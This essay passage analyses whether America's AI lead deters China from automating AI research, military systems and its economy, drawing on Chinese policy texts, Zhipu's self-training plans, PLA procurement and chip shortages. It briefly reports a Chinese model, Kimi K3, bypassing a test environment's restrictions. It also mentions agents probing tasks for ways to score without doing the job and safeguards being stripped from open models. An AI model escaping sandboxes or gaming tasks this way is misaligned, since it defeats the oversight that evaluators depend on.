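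Qing saw the speed of AI as a problem because rules take years to negotiate, but proposed making governance faster rather than slowing AI down, with better tools for testing models, tracing flaws and responding to emergencies. Qing also wanted industry to have room to experiment within firm safety limits, and safeguards to keep AI under human control. Rivals, Qing recommended, should start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects like climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. A government that expected an intelligence explosion soon would presumably want to start with subjects more closely related to it.

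Readers disagree about how much the essay means. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The key phrase, *zhineng baofa*, can mean an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, but some Chinese readers take it as a looser "burst" of intelligence.

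On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website published *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), a long extract from the essay. It kept the sentence about human survival and left out the attack on export controls. The editors evidently accepted the warning, so it was probably not a slip. Still, republishing an essay is much weaker evidence of policy than a speech by Xi or a new regulation. The warning is best read as a view that the Party is willing to publish under its own name and that fits what its regulators have been writing since 2024.

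### How Beijing answered the calls to slow down

Chinese officials had an opportunity to endorse a slowdown two months before the essay, when Dario Amodei published a letter on 12 September calling on the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit" for AI. He also wanted Washington to keep advanced chips from China, and said democracies should slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead.

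Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder good governance. Many Western reports treated this as a dismissal of warnings about AI itself. Chen Qingrui (2026), in the Global Times' *US AI race mind-set*, presented it as a reply to rhetoric like Amodei's, including his claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security. Chen's reading seems at least as good, because Guo listed fear-mongering alongside confrontation and competition. Martin reported that on the same day China's cyberspace regulator published a new version of its safety framework, which names loss of control as a core risk. Guo's remark is therefore poor evidence that Beijing thinks the danger is imaginary.

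China's reaction to Anthropic's proposed slowdown is much better evidence that Beijing distrusts the people proposing it than that the American lead worries Beijing. The Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called the proposal a "Cold War" tactic. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told the paper that AI governance should not become a way to lock in an existing technological advantage. The suspicion is understandable, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said openly that he wanted to preserve the American lead. Under his terms, China would stay behind by promising to go slowly. Stalin had a similar objection to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

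Some Chinese engineers react even more strongly. Shengyu Liu of DeepSeek compared Anthropic getting advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), a Fortune report that ChinaTechNews republished. Liu wanted cheap, open frontier models for everyone because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide them. He is one engineer posting on social media, but his comparison shows how a rival's lead can make someone hurry, since nobody who believed Hitler was close to a bomb would have advised the Allies to slow down.

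### Do Chinese leaders believe in superintelligence?

How much an American lead in automating AI research worries Beijing depends on what China's leaders expect AI to become. Being a few months behind might seem disastrous to them if they expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but it would hardly matter to them if they expect a very useful technology that spreads through the economy over decades.

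Many analysts think the leadership holds the second view. Kyle Chan, for example, testified to Congress that Chinese policymakers want more productive industries. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Fortune that Xi sees AI as "the new internet", a rare chance to change the balance of technological power. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) connects China's approach to AI with its long history of treating science as a means of development and state-building.

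Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Fortune that the Chinese public seldom discusses existential threats from AI. But he said that China's safety researchers were very concerned about loss of control, and that Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models.

Chinese companies may be moving faster than the officials who regulate them. Zhipu, Tang's company, wants its next model to train itself completely, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. His impression is that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence.

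We can't tell from the official texts whether the American lead worries Beijing. The sudden leap in intelligence that the regulators describe and the intelligence explosion that Qing describes are close to what Americans mean by superintelligence, and the *People's Daily* (2026), the Party's newspaper, printed a conversation about superintelligence in January. So Chinese officials clearly know the idea. But they write about it as an accident to guard against, while many Americans also see it as a prize for getting there first. Chinese officials could believe that superintelligence is possible without believing that the country that builds it will control it.

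If Xi sees it that way, the American lead should discourage China less than race theory suggests, because he would still get most of what he wants by coming second.

### What public statements can't show

None of this evidence comes from the private deliberations of China's leaders. Victor (2024), a former senior China analyst at the Pentagon who had access to much better sources than a newspaper does, writes in *China's Thickening Information Fog* that China has been a "hard target" for American intelligence since 1949. If China's leaders had quietly decided to hold back out of fear, they would have little reason to announce it, and the public record would probably look much as it does now.

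The people who do speak publicly often gain something by sounding worried. Zhou sells security software, Wang Li's employer sells military electronics, and Chen's ministry is more important when China has more enemies. But foreign ministry officials gain from sounding calm and reasonable, particularly to developing countries that China wants on its side. Statements that go against the speaker's interests are the most useful, but they are rare. Li and Du's advice to the PLA to be careful with AI may be one, because people who study military AI usually benefit from enthusiasm about it.

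Translation causes another problem because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese text about "AI safety" may therefore be about keeping control of a model or of what citizens read. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, warns that Chinese ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally from Western ones. Chen's list fits that warning because it begins with threats to the Party's rule.

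### Would any of these worries make China hold back?

The fear of attack has the strongest evidence in 2026, because a serving minister named two American models as signs of the danger. The evidence for the fear of being cut off is nearly as strong, and China's dependence on foreign chips makes that fear credible. Worry about falling behind is common among specialists but less visible among officials, who can point to Chinese successes like K3. All three worries encourage China to go faster. Zhou wants a Chinese Mythos, Chen wants self-reliance, and the writers in the Lancaster study wanted to catch up.

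Loss of control is the only one of the four concerns that gives China a reason to restrain itself. Chinese regulators have written about it in three successive frameworks, so the concern is probably more than rhetoric. So far they have responded with tests, monitoring and rules for AI agents, and neither Xi nor *Qiushi* has called for slower development. If Xi or *Qiushi* did, the American lead would not be the cause, because a Chinese system can escape too. In August, British testers found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had bypassed the restrictions on a test environment.

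Because the most capable systems are American, Beijing can't remove this danger by slowing down its own companies. It can try to persuade Washington to be more careful, and it can do that without slowing those companies at all.

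## Is China holding back from automating AI research?

Several Chinese companies advertise their attempts to automate AI research, even though this is what the American lead should discourage most, because AI that improves AI could turn a small lead into a large one.

Zhipu, Tang Jie's company, has been the most explicit. In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), it told investors that it was working towards "Fully Self Training", in which each generation of its GLM models builds the environments that train the next. This is less than the completely self-training model that some reports described.

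Zhipu is also spending heavily on the idea. It announced in September that it was raising about HK$39 billion, on the same weekend that Dario Amodei proposed a speed limit for AI. About 60 percent of the money, or roughly $3 billion, will go to the next GLM model, the self-training system and computing infrastructure, according to QbitAI's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* ("Zhipu Gives an Early Glimpse of GLM-6.0"). That is more than nine times what Zhipu spent on research and development in the first half of the year.

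### What Chinese companies have automated so far

Zhipu wants AI to produce its training data, its practice environments and the software that runs its models. For data, one model writes problems and solutions, another tests them, and people check a sample. For environments, agents build practice tasks from jobs that would take a senior engineer several days. Other agents then attempt each task to confirm it can be solved, and their attempts help expose ways to score without doing the job.

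Zhipu has reported the most progress in software. An agent based on GLM-5.3 helped adapt a cheaper model, GLM-5.3-Flash, to a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips. According to Yicai (2026), a financial news site, Tang wrote on 17 September that the agent had done most of the job, that the adaptation had taken two weeks, and that the system now handled 3.2 times as much work. He added that full recursive self-improvement was still far off.

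Zhipu had claimed less in its results, where it wrote that the agent "assisted engineers" and halved the time needed to develop operators, the low-level routines that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. It also acknowledged that "a large number of engineers still stand in this loop". The results are probably the better guide, because a listed company can get into legal trouble for misleading its investors.

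Other companies have automated different parts of the work. The examples below come from Leiphone's *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统* (roughly, "Three Million Sandboxes a Day, and 100,000 Chips Writing Their Own System"), an October survey in the Chinese technology press. A sandbox is a sealed-off computer environment where an agent can practise without doing damage.

| Company | What the AI does | Reported result |
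| --- | --- | --- |
| ModelBest | Writes the software used to train models | Matched Nvidia's version in 8 hours and beat it in 2.5 days |
| DeepSeek | Helps to build sandboxes for training agents | About three million sandboxes a day |
| Moonshot AI | Watches training runs and repairs faults | Picks the best of 26 recovery plans and restores the run |
| Zhipu, with Tsinghua University | Rewrites the software that controls an agent's tools and budget | Cost per task fell by 53 percent, with no loss of accuracy |

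Leiphone estimated that ModelBest's training software would have taken three to five top engineers more than six months. Tencent has gone beyond automating engineering. Its research agent, Hyra-1.0, is meant to improve itself while it works on AI development and scientific problems, according to 0dev's *Tencent Releases Hyra-1.0, a Research Agent Capable of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

Most of these jobs have a clear measure of success, such as whether a program runs faster. Choosing what to research is harder to automate. Tang said the greatest difficulty was getting a model to judge reliably when to stop, when to correct itself and how to evaluate its own training. American companies have published stronger results here. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time,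 according to the Institute for Progress.

People remain heavily involved in America too. In a survey of the field for the Chinese business site Huxiu, Wang Lingyi (2026) reports that AI writes more than 75 percent of production code at Google, but only 11.9 percent of proposed changes go through with very little human interaction. No Chinese company has published a comparable figure for its whole research operation, so the difference between the two countries is hard to measure.

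In September, 35 researchers from Chinese universities and companies published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which divides the path to self-improving AI into five stages, as CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) reported. On that scale, most systems at leading companies worldwide are between the first and second stages.

Leiphone adds that no Chinese company has yet dared to let AI rewrite the parameters of its main model. There is a good technical reason for this, so it need not be a sign of restraint. Wang describes an experiment in which a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own parameters and got 6.6 percentage points better at unfamiliar mathematics problems. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse. Because the results are so uneven, a company short of chips has better uses for them.

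Chinese companies also have reasons to exaggerate. Zhipu's shares rose 8 percent on the day of Tang's post, and Leiphone estimates that a start-up can add at least a fifth to its valuation by putting "Self-Training" in its pitch to investors. The announcements are therefore weak evidence of how much research AI is doing, but better evidence that the companies are not deterred, because a company that feared an American response to this work would have little reason to publicise it.

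### Does Beijing encourage the work or limit it?

Although China's cyberspace regulator and *Qiushi* have both warned of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence, state institutions support some of the research that could lead to one.

In March, Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, told the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. Her audience was full of senior policymakers and investors, according to *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026). Tsinghua, a state university, helped DeepSeek build its sandbox system. One of Tsinghua's research centres, TsinghuaC3I, lists AI systems that "design and develop their own successors" among its subjects.

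This suggests that Beijing hasn't told researchers to stay away from the subject, though it doesn't amount to a national plan. A forum can invite a speaker without adopting her forecast, and professors at state universities choose many of their own topics. Officials could have warned companies in private, but then Zhipu would be raising $3 billion partly for a project its government opposed, while also planning a Shanghai share listing that needs Chinese regulators' approval.

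Zhipu has set its own limit by promising that people will keep the final say in assessing its models' abilities and risks, and that it will invite outside institutions to evaluate them independently. Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang regards recursive self-improvement as a critical path to artificial general intelligence, but has also warned that it creates new risks for human oversight. Zhipu presents its safeguards as a way to earn the trust of customers and the public, which it would want even if America had no AI industry.

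### Why a shortage of compute slows automated research

A company short of chips can still run a decent business. Each request needs only a tiny share of its compute, and the company can offer a smaller model, raise prices or make customers wait. Zhipu had more than 7.4 million registered companies and developers by August, and it now relies on Chinese chips for much of the computing that answers their requests.

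Research is more demanding because nobody knows which ideas will work. A company with plenty of chips can test a hundred ideas at once, drop the ninety that fail and try the other ten on a larger model. A company with a tenth as many chips has to test ten ideas at a time, or test each one on a model so small that the result may not hold for a larger one.

The research agents need chips too. A human researcher can think about a problem all afternoon without using any compute, but an agent uses some for every step of its reasoning. Running a thousand agents takes about as much compute as serving a thousand very demanding customers around the clock, but it brings in no revenue.

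Training these agents is also expensive. They learn long tasks by trial and feedback, and an agent may work for hours before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded, so it needs a huge number of attempts. Moonshot created more than 51 million sandboxes while training and testing Kimi K3. Sandboxes can run on ordinary processors, but the model working inside them needs AI chips. A person or an automated system must then check that each supposed improvement is real. In one study that Wang cites, checking accounted for 75 to 94 percent of the cost of self-improvement.

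Serving customers also takes chips that could be used for research. Suppose an American company has 1,000 units of compute, a Chinese company has 100, and each needs 50 to serve its customers. The American company has 950 left for research and the Chinese company has 50, so a ten-to-one advantage in total compute becomes a nineteen-to-one advantage in research compute.

Automation could then widen the difference in speed. Suppose that a research project takes *h* days of human work and *r* days of running experiments, one after the other, and that agents do the human part *a* times faster. Automation speeds up the whole project by a factor of

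$$\frac{h + r}{h/a + r}$$

Agents save human time, which helps a company less if its engineers spend most of their time waiting for chips. Suppose a project needs five days of human work, and agents can do that work ten times faster. If an American company's experiments take another five days, automation shortens the project from 10 days to 5.5, so the company works about 1.8 times as fast. If a Chinese company needs 20 days for the same experiments because it has fewer chips, its project shrinks only from 25 days to 20.5, and it works about 1.2 times as fast. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them.

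Chinese companies would therefore automate less research than American ones even if they did not fear America. Their founders complain about compute. In December Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, gave his company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and said that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*).

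Zhipu trained its last three main models on the same base, finished in January, and put its effort into later stages of training. Tang told analysts that this was deliberate (National Business Daily, 2026), but he also said it was debatable how large a model the company should train with limited compute.

### Why the shortage also makes automation attractive

A company that can't buy enough chips has more to gain from making better use of the ones it has. Agents are well suited to this work because they can test a new routine on a handful of chips and time it to see immediately whether it is faster. The software for Chinese chips is also less mature than Nvidia's, so agents have more to improve.

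This helps to explain why Zhipu began by using its agent to make GLM models cheaper to run on Chinese chips, which were the chips it could get. ModelBest likewise used AI to adapt its software to new chips, a job that Leiphone reports now takes days instead of months. DeepSeek has spent years reducing the compute that capable models need, and its work on agents continues that effort.

Yan said that MiniMax had increased M4's efficiency 55-fold in two months, which he credited to his team's redesign of the model and hardware. A founder's figure from a launch event deserves some caution, but it suggests that a company under pressure may find large efficiency gains.

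However, some of these gains only bring a Chinese company level with those that can buy Nvidia's chips. After Zhipu's engineers and their agent tripled the system's performance, running GLM on Chinese chips offered about the same value for money as running it on imported ones. American companies can also use agents to improve efficiency, and if both sides triple what they get from their chips, the ratio between them stays the same.

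The scarcity of compute therefore seems to affect what Chinese companies automate more than whether they automate. They have begun with software that uses their chips more efficiently, and they have less compute for the large, speculative experiments that might produce a very different model.

### Getting the leader's automation without building it

A Chinese company may not have to build its own automated researcher. It could pay for access to an American one, or learn from people who have worked on such systems. Yao Shunyu, the Tencent scientist who called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", used to work at OpenAI and now hopes to set up a long-term organisation in China to pursue artificial general intelligence, according to NDTV. A company could also distil an American model's research skills into its own, or a government could steal the model's parameters.

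None of these would give China everything. An American company can close a customer's account, and it may never sell its best research agents. With a tenth of the compute, China could run only about a tenth as many copies of a stolen model. It would also lack the leader's records of failed experiments, which can save a researcher months.

Even so, if Chinese companies can gain some of the leader's experience whenever an American company releases a model, they may never fall so far behind that it makes sense to give up.

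Copying also makes restraint harder to recognise. A company that runs few research agents may have decided against them, or it may be waiting until it can copy good ones cheaply. In the second case it could start running many more within weeks, and Washington could infer very little about its next move from its earlier restraint.

### Deterred, constrained or uninterested?

Fear of America, a shortage of chips and a lack of interest could each lead China to automate less AI research, but each should produce different evidence.

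| What to look at | If China were deterred | If it were constrained | If it were uninterested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public statements | Silence, or warnings about how America would respond | Ambitious plans and complaints about chips | Little mention of the subject |
| New money and chips | Companies keep them out of automated research | Companies put them into automated research | Companies put them into ordinary products |
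| What companies automate | They avoid steps that might alarm Washington, even cheap ones | They begin with cheap steps and those that save compute | They automate only what customers will pay for |
| News of American progress | They become more cautious | They go as fast as their chips allow | They hardly react |

The companies' conduct best fits the pattern we would expect if constraints were holding them back. Tang, Luo and Yao all speak of self-improving AI as something to pursue, while Yan and Tang both describe compute as a limit. Zhipu's plans for its new money support this reading particularly well. According to QbitAI, Zhipu told investors that conditions for obtaining good computing resources were fairly favourable, and that it would buy and rent more of them. Zhipu responded to the constraint easing a little by planning more automated research.

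Much of this evidence comes from Zhipu, which has to explain its decisions to shareholders. DeepSeek and ByteDance are private and can disclose as little as they choose. A survey of companies that publish work on automating AI research will also miss any that have quietly decided not to automate it.

Lack of interest in automating AI research may explain some of the record. A company can want an agent that cuts the cost of serving customers without being interested in recursive self-improvement, and much of what Chinese companies now call recursive self-improvement is ordinary engineering done faster. Lack of interest is more plausible for Beijing than for the companies, since officials have put more emphasis on spreading AI through the economy. But it doesn't explain why Zhipu would tell investors that it wants each model to help train the next.

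There is very little sign of deterrence. The closest thing to it is companies' reluctance to let AI rewrite their main models, which the experimental results are enough to explain. No company or official has publicly named an American response as a reason to go slowly. China's leaders may have quietly decided against a crash programme of automated research because they fear Washington, but that would have done little to restrain the companies, which are already automating as much as they can manage and afford.

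## Is China holding back from automating its armed forces and economy?

The PLA advertises for suppliers of AI, so outsiders can read about some of its plans. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analysed more than 9,000 unclassified AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The requests range from submarine detection to psychological warfare, which suggests that the PLA is not afraid to automate.

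### Intelligentization and war between systems

Chinese leaders divide the PLA's modernization into three overlapping phases. In mechanization, the PLA acquires modern ships, tanks and aircraft. In informatization, it links them through sensors and data networks. Intelligentization adds AI that sorts the data, advises commanders and steers machines.

This last phase follows from how Chinese strategists expect to fight. They think of a modern armed force as a "system of systems". Hitting a ship hundreds of miles away, for example, requires a satellite to find it, a network to carry its position to a headquarters, a commander to choose a weapon, and updates to the missile as the ship moves. If the network fails, the satellite and the missile are of little use. PLA doctrine therefore calls for paralysing an enemy by striking its sensors, networks and command posts, an approach called system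 destruction warfare. A related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, involves using AI to find the enemy's weak points and help strike them.

The PLA's forces have weak points too. If either side can disable the other by finding and striking its weak points first, falling behind in military AI is very dangerous. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul wrote in their Foreign Affairs essay *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) that Beijing expects whichever military better develops and adopts AI to gain a major advantage in future wars. If Beijing believes that, it will want to hurry when a rival is ahead.

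### What the PLA is buying

One request in the CSET collection was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict how events abroad would develop, and for tools to make and detect deepfakes. Many sought ways to find American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA is trying out many ideas cheaply. The collection leaves out classified purchases and contains no major weapons, so it is better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what it has.

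The Department of War's latest annual report on China's military, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), describes the systems that Chinese companies displayed at the 2024 Zhuhai air show, including trucks and aircraft that could launch swarms of drones, and a fighter meant to direct unmanned "wingmen". The AI in these systems was either promised for the future or gave modest help with narrow tasks. Operators generally still had to fly unmanned craft remotely, program fixed targets in advance or guide them heavily in other ways. The PLA was also still working out its doctrine for intelligentized war.

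The Foreign Affairs essay gives a more alarming account, arguing that the PLA "is delivering". The accounts may differ partly because the Pentagon mostly describes 2024. But the essay's main example is drone swarms that the PLA is still developing, so the two disagree less than they seem to. China may be ahead in some specialities. Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China’s military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) cites an analyst in Taiwan who thinks it has perhaps overtaken the United States in AI for drone swarms.

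More recently the PLA has become interested in commercial language models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes procurement records that two committees of the House of Representatives collected. In October 2024 the PLA wanted Zhipu's models for an office network. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. That July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where people practise hacking and defence, and asked for help with "intelligent attack". The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA used DeepSeek.

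Chinese military researchers have also trained defence systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The American lead evidently did not deter these researchers, and it gave them better models to copy.

### What slows the PLA down

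Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, studied 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which experts discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of them, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. The experts worried about poor military data, a lack of high-end sensors, weak testing, and communications that might fail in a major war. Many thought the PLA was behind the American military. Some warned that unreliable AI could kill civilians, hit Chinese forces or escalate a conflict.

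The biggest change since then is that China now has good language models, which it barely had in 2022. An officer who wants one no longer depends on a state arms company to develop it, because several of the best are free to download and can run on a military network.

Data is still a problem because AI for war needs material that isn't on the internet, such as classified images of enemy equipment and the signals from particular radars. The PLA hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own. It is studying Ukraine's drone tactics more systematically than any other outside power, but it can learn only so much from a war it is not fighting, as The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026) observes.

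Chips have become a bigger problem since the American export controls began. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) found that the PLA still wants Nvidia's chips because Chinese ones don't meet its needs, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Between 2019 and 2025, organisations linked to the PLA repeatedly sought advanced Nvidia chips for cybersecurity, nuclear simulations and AI development. The commission exists to warn Congress about China, but the procurement notices are hard to dismiss, because an army doesn't usually ask for a banned foreign product if a domestic one is as good.

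The most distinctively Chinese obstacle is political. A PLA unit has both a commander and a political commissar, who represents the Communist Party. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) argue in *Peace Disease* that this could cause confusion in combat and limit initiative. They also think the PLA could struggle with targets it had not planned for in advance. AI might find such a target in seconds, but that would not help much if the commander and commissar took far longer to agree on what to do about it.

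Xi's purges have made this worse. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the PLA's last two top leaders with substantial operational experience. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, sees both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI as responses to Xi's distrust of his officers. Probasco and her co-authors similarly found that the PLA wants AI to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. Distrust therefore pushes the PLA towards automation, even though the party's way of controlling officers makes automation harder to use.

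The Chinese military's official position is that machines should not replace commanders. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles in the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, for statements that a human commander has the final say over AI. The number of these statements rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, slightly faster than the newspaper's coverage of AI. The search relied on keywords, and newspaper articles can't show what officers would do in a war. The newspaper argues that only a human being can bear responsibility for war, and it was making this argument years before Trump and Xi discussed human control of military AI.

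| Obstacle | Would it go away if America had no lead in AI? |
| --- | --- |
| Party control and purges | No, they come from Xi's distrust of his officers |
| Too little combat data | No, China would still not have fought a recent war |
| Doubts about reliability | No, a faulty system is dangerous to its own side |
| Too few advanced chips | Not by itself, because America could still restrict sales |

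### Fear of America as a motive

The PLA treats its fear of American power as a reason to automate. None of these obstacles is fear of how Washington would respond to Chinese automation. The Pentagon reports that the PLA measures its concepts and capabilities against those of the United States, which it calls the "strong enemy". According to Bresnick, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a rare opportunity to leapfrog competitors by overtaking them "on the curve". The Lancaster study of military journals likewise found that American success sped up Chinese plans.

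Most of the American strengths that worry the PLA predate language models. The PLA's requests for ways to track submarines and disable satellites would make sense even if DeepSeek had the best model in the world, because the United States would still have its submarines and satellites. China responded to American strengths in much the same way after 1991, when it built missiles to keep American aircraft carriers away from its coast. The US lead in AI probably adds some urgency, but Chinese officers had plenty of other reasons to want military AI.

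American power may still deter China from attacking Taiwan. A government can decide not to start a war this year while building the drones it would need to win one later. Peace in the Taiwan Strait is therefore not evidence that China is holding back from military automation, nor does rapid automation suggest that American deterrence has failed there.

One objection is that procurement records show only what the PLA asked for. They would not record a decision by its leaders against an alarming system, such as one that launches missiles without human approval. The PLA could be restraining itself in that way, but it would have good reasons to do so even without America's lead, starting with the danger that such a system might attack the wrong target.

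### When a lead of months matters in war

Before an army can use a new model, it has to connect the model to its own data, test it, train people to use it and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is turning a prototype into something people trust in operations. He argued that once models are good enough, the advantage moves to whoever deploys them faster and has better data.

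Suppose the best Chinese model is $g$ months behind the best American one, and that Chinese and American forces take $F_C$ and $F_A$ months to put a new model into service. China's lag in the field is then

$$g + F_C - F_A$$

If Chinese models trail American ones by seven months and each country takes 36 months to field a model, China fields equivalent models seven months later. If China takes only 24 months, it fields them five months earlier, even though its newest models are worse. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest difference in fielding speed can cancel today's entire lead.

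It is unclear which side is automating faster. The PLA's deadlines of three to six months are for small experiments, and an experiment can take years to become a weapon. The Pentagon is notoriously slow to buy things, although in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy that treats moving too slowly as riskier than moving imperfectly. In 2026 the Pentagon also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. On the other hand, American forces have much more combat experience, and experienced officers are probably better at noticing when an AI system is wrong.

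Many weapons can't use a frontier model. The Pentagon can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so troops would lose them if an enemy cut the connection. A drone needs a model small enough to run on board, so a lead in the largest models may matter little for drones.

Hacking is different because $F_C$ and $F_A$ can be very short. If a new model finds a flaw in a bank's software on Monday, an attacker might exploit it on Tuesday. This is why Mythos alarmed Chinese security specialists within weeks, even though it had no battlefield role.

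In September an American AI company reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. By this measure, Zhipu was still about five months behind. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the Select Committee on China, took the report as proof that it is no longer safe to assume China is six months behind in hacking. The change was in access, because anyone can download Zhipu's model and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

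An American lead in hacking is therefore temporarily valuable for repairing American software and exploiting flaws in Chinese software. Chinese leaders are unlikely to respond by giving up their own hacking models, which could help them find those flaws first.

### AI Plus and the races China is running

Chinese leaders have pushed automation more openly in the economy than in the PLA. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its main policy for AI Plus, the programme for spreading AI through the economy. The policy aims for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The targets are vague, because almost any new phone or car could count as a smart device, but they give local officials a clear direction.

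In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told Congress that China is running several races. Chinese officials and most of the industry care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines than about compute and the race to artificial general intelligence. If everything depended on those two, he said, the United States would have a decisive advantage.

Chinese developers compete on efficiency mainly because they have to. They use only some of a model's parameters for each piece of text, and store them less precisely to save memory. American companies use these techniques too, but Chan thinks they are more central in China because compute and money are scarcer there. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026.

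To encourage adoption, many Chinese companies let anyone download their models. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive called fast, capable and cheap. However, American companies still earn far more from their models.

China is strongest in robotics. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in American factories. Chinese companies building new kinds of robots can also draw on suppliers of batteries, sensors and electric vehicles. Humanoids are still a tiny business compared with factory robots, but Unitree made more than 5,000 of them in 2025, and local governments have helped set up laboratories where people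 operate robots to produce training data.

Factories could give China another advantage. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that when factories adopt AI, they produce data that companies can use to build better industrial AI, which more factories then adopt. Since open models need less compute, this loop depends less and less on the best chips. If this is right, an American lead in chatbots and coding agents won't stop China from getting ahead in factory automation.

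Some of this may be wishful thinking, since China is behind in the most important race. Chan himself noted that Google's Waymo and Tesla are widely seen as the leaders in self-driving, and that American companies have the best models for controlling robots. A country that automated AI research might soon use that research to design better robots and run its factories more efficiently. But it would still have to build the robots, and China has far more factories that can build them.

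### Is China really ahead in adoption?

China clearly leads in robot installations, but perhaps not in everyday use of AI. The Cipher Brief reported that Stanford's latest AI Index ranks the United States 24th in the world for AI use, at 28 percent of the population. Microsoft estimated China's rate at about 16 percent at the end of 2025, but China's official internet centre counted 602 million users of generative AI at about the same time, or 43 percent of the population. Microsoft's estimate may miss many users of Chinese apps, and the official count may include people who have tried a chatbot once.

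Surveys of companies are no clearer. In 2024 the software company SAS found that 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones. But 24 percent of American organisations had fully implemented it, compared with 19 percent of Chinese ones. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that it is unclear whether China has any advantage in spreading AI. A plan to put AI everywhere is hard to carry out, particularly in small firms with little money and few programmers.

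### The fear of unemployment

The risk to jobs is one reason for Chinese leaders to be careful about automation. Unemployment among non-students aged 16 to 24 reached 18.9 percent in August 2025. That month the State Council issued its AI Plus policy, in which it told officials to assess the risk to employment and steer innovation towards uses that create jobs. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised a case in which arbitrators ruled that a company had broken the law by dismissing a worker because AI had taken over the job.

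China also has reasons to automate faster. Its working-age population is shrinking, and factory owners in many places struggle to fill tiring and repetitive jobs. Replacing a retired welder with a robot causes little political trouble, but using an AI agent to do a new graduate's work is more likely to cause some, because graduates already find it hard to get work.

We might therefore expect Beijing to encourage robots more readily than office automation. If China does automate offices more slowly, the reason would much more likely be concern about unemployment than caution about America, though someone in Washington could easily assume the latter.

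### Does the lead slow, speed up or redirect Chinese automation?

American power in general speeds up the automation of China's armed forces and directs it against particular American strengths, such as submarines and satellites. The American lead in AI models matters most in hacking, where it encourages China to catch up. China's shortage of chips slows some military automation, especially simulations and large command systems, but small drones need much less compute.

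The American lead in models slows the automation of China's economy very little, since a slightly older model is good enough for most work. Restrictions on chips have more effect, partly by pushing Chinese companies towards domestic hardware. Chan cites an estimate that Chinese companies supplied nearly 41 percent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90 percent of the market before 2023. Because Chinese chips are weaker, their share of computing power is smaller than their share of sales.

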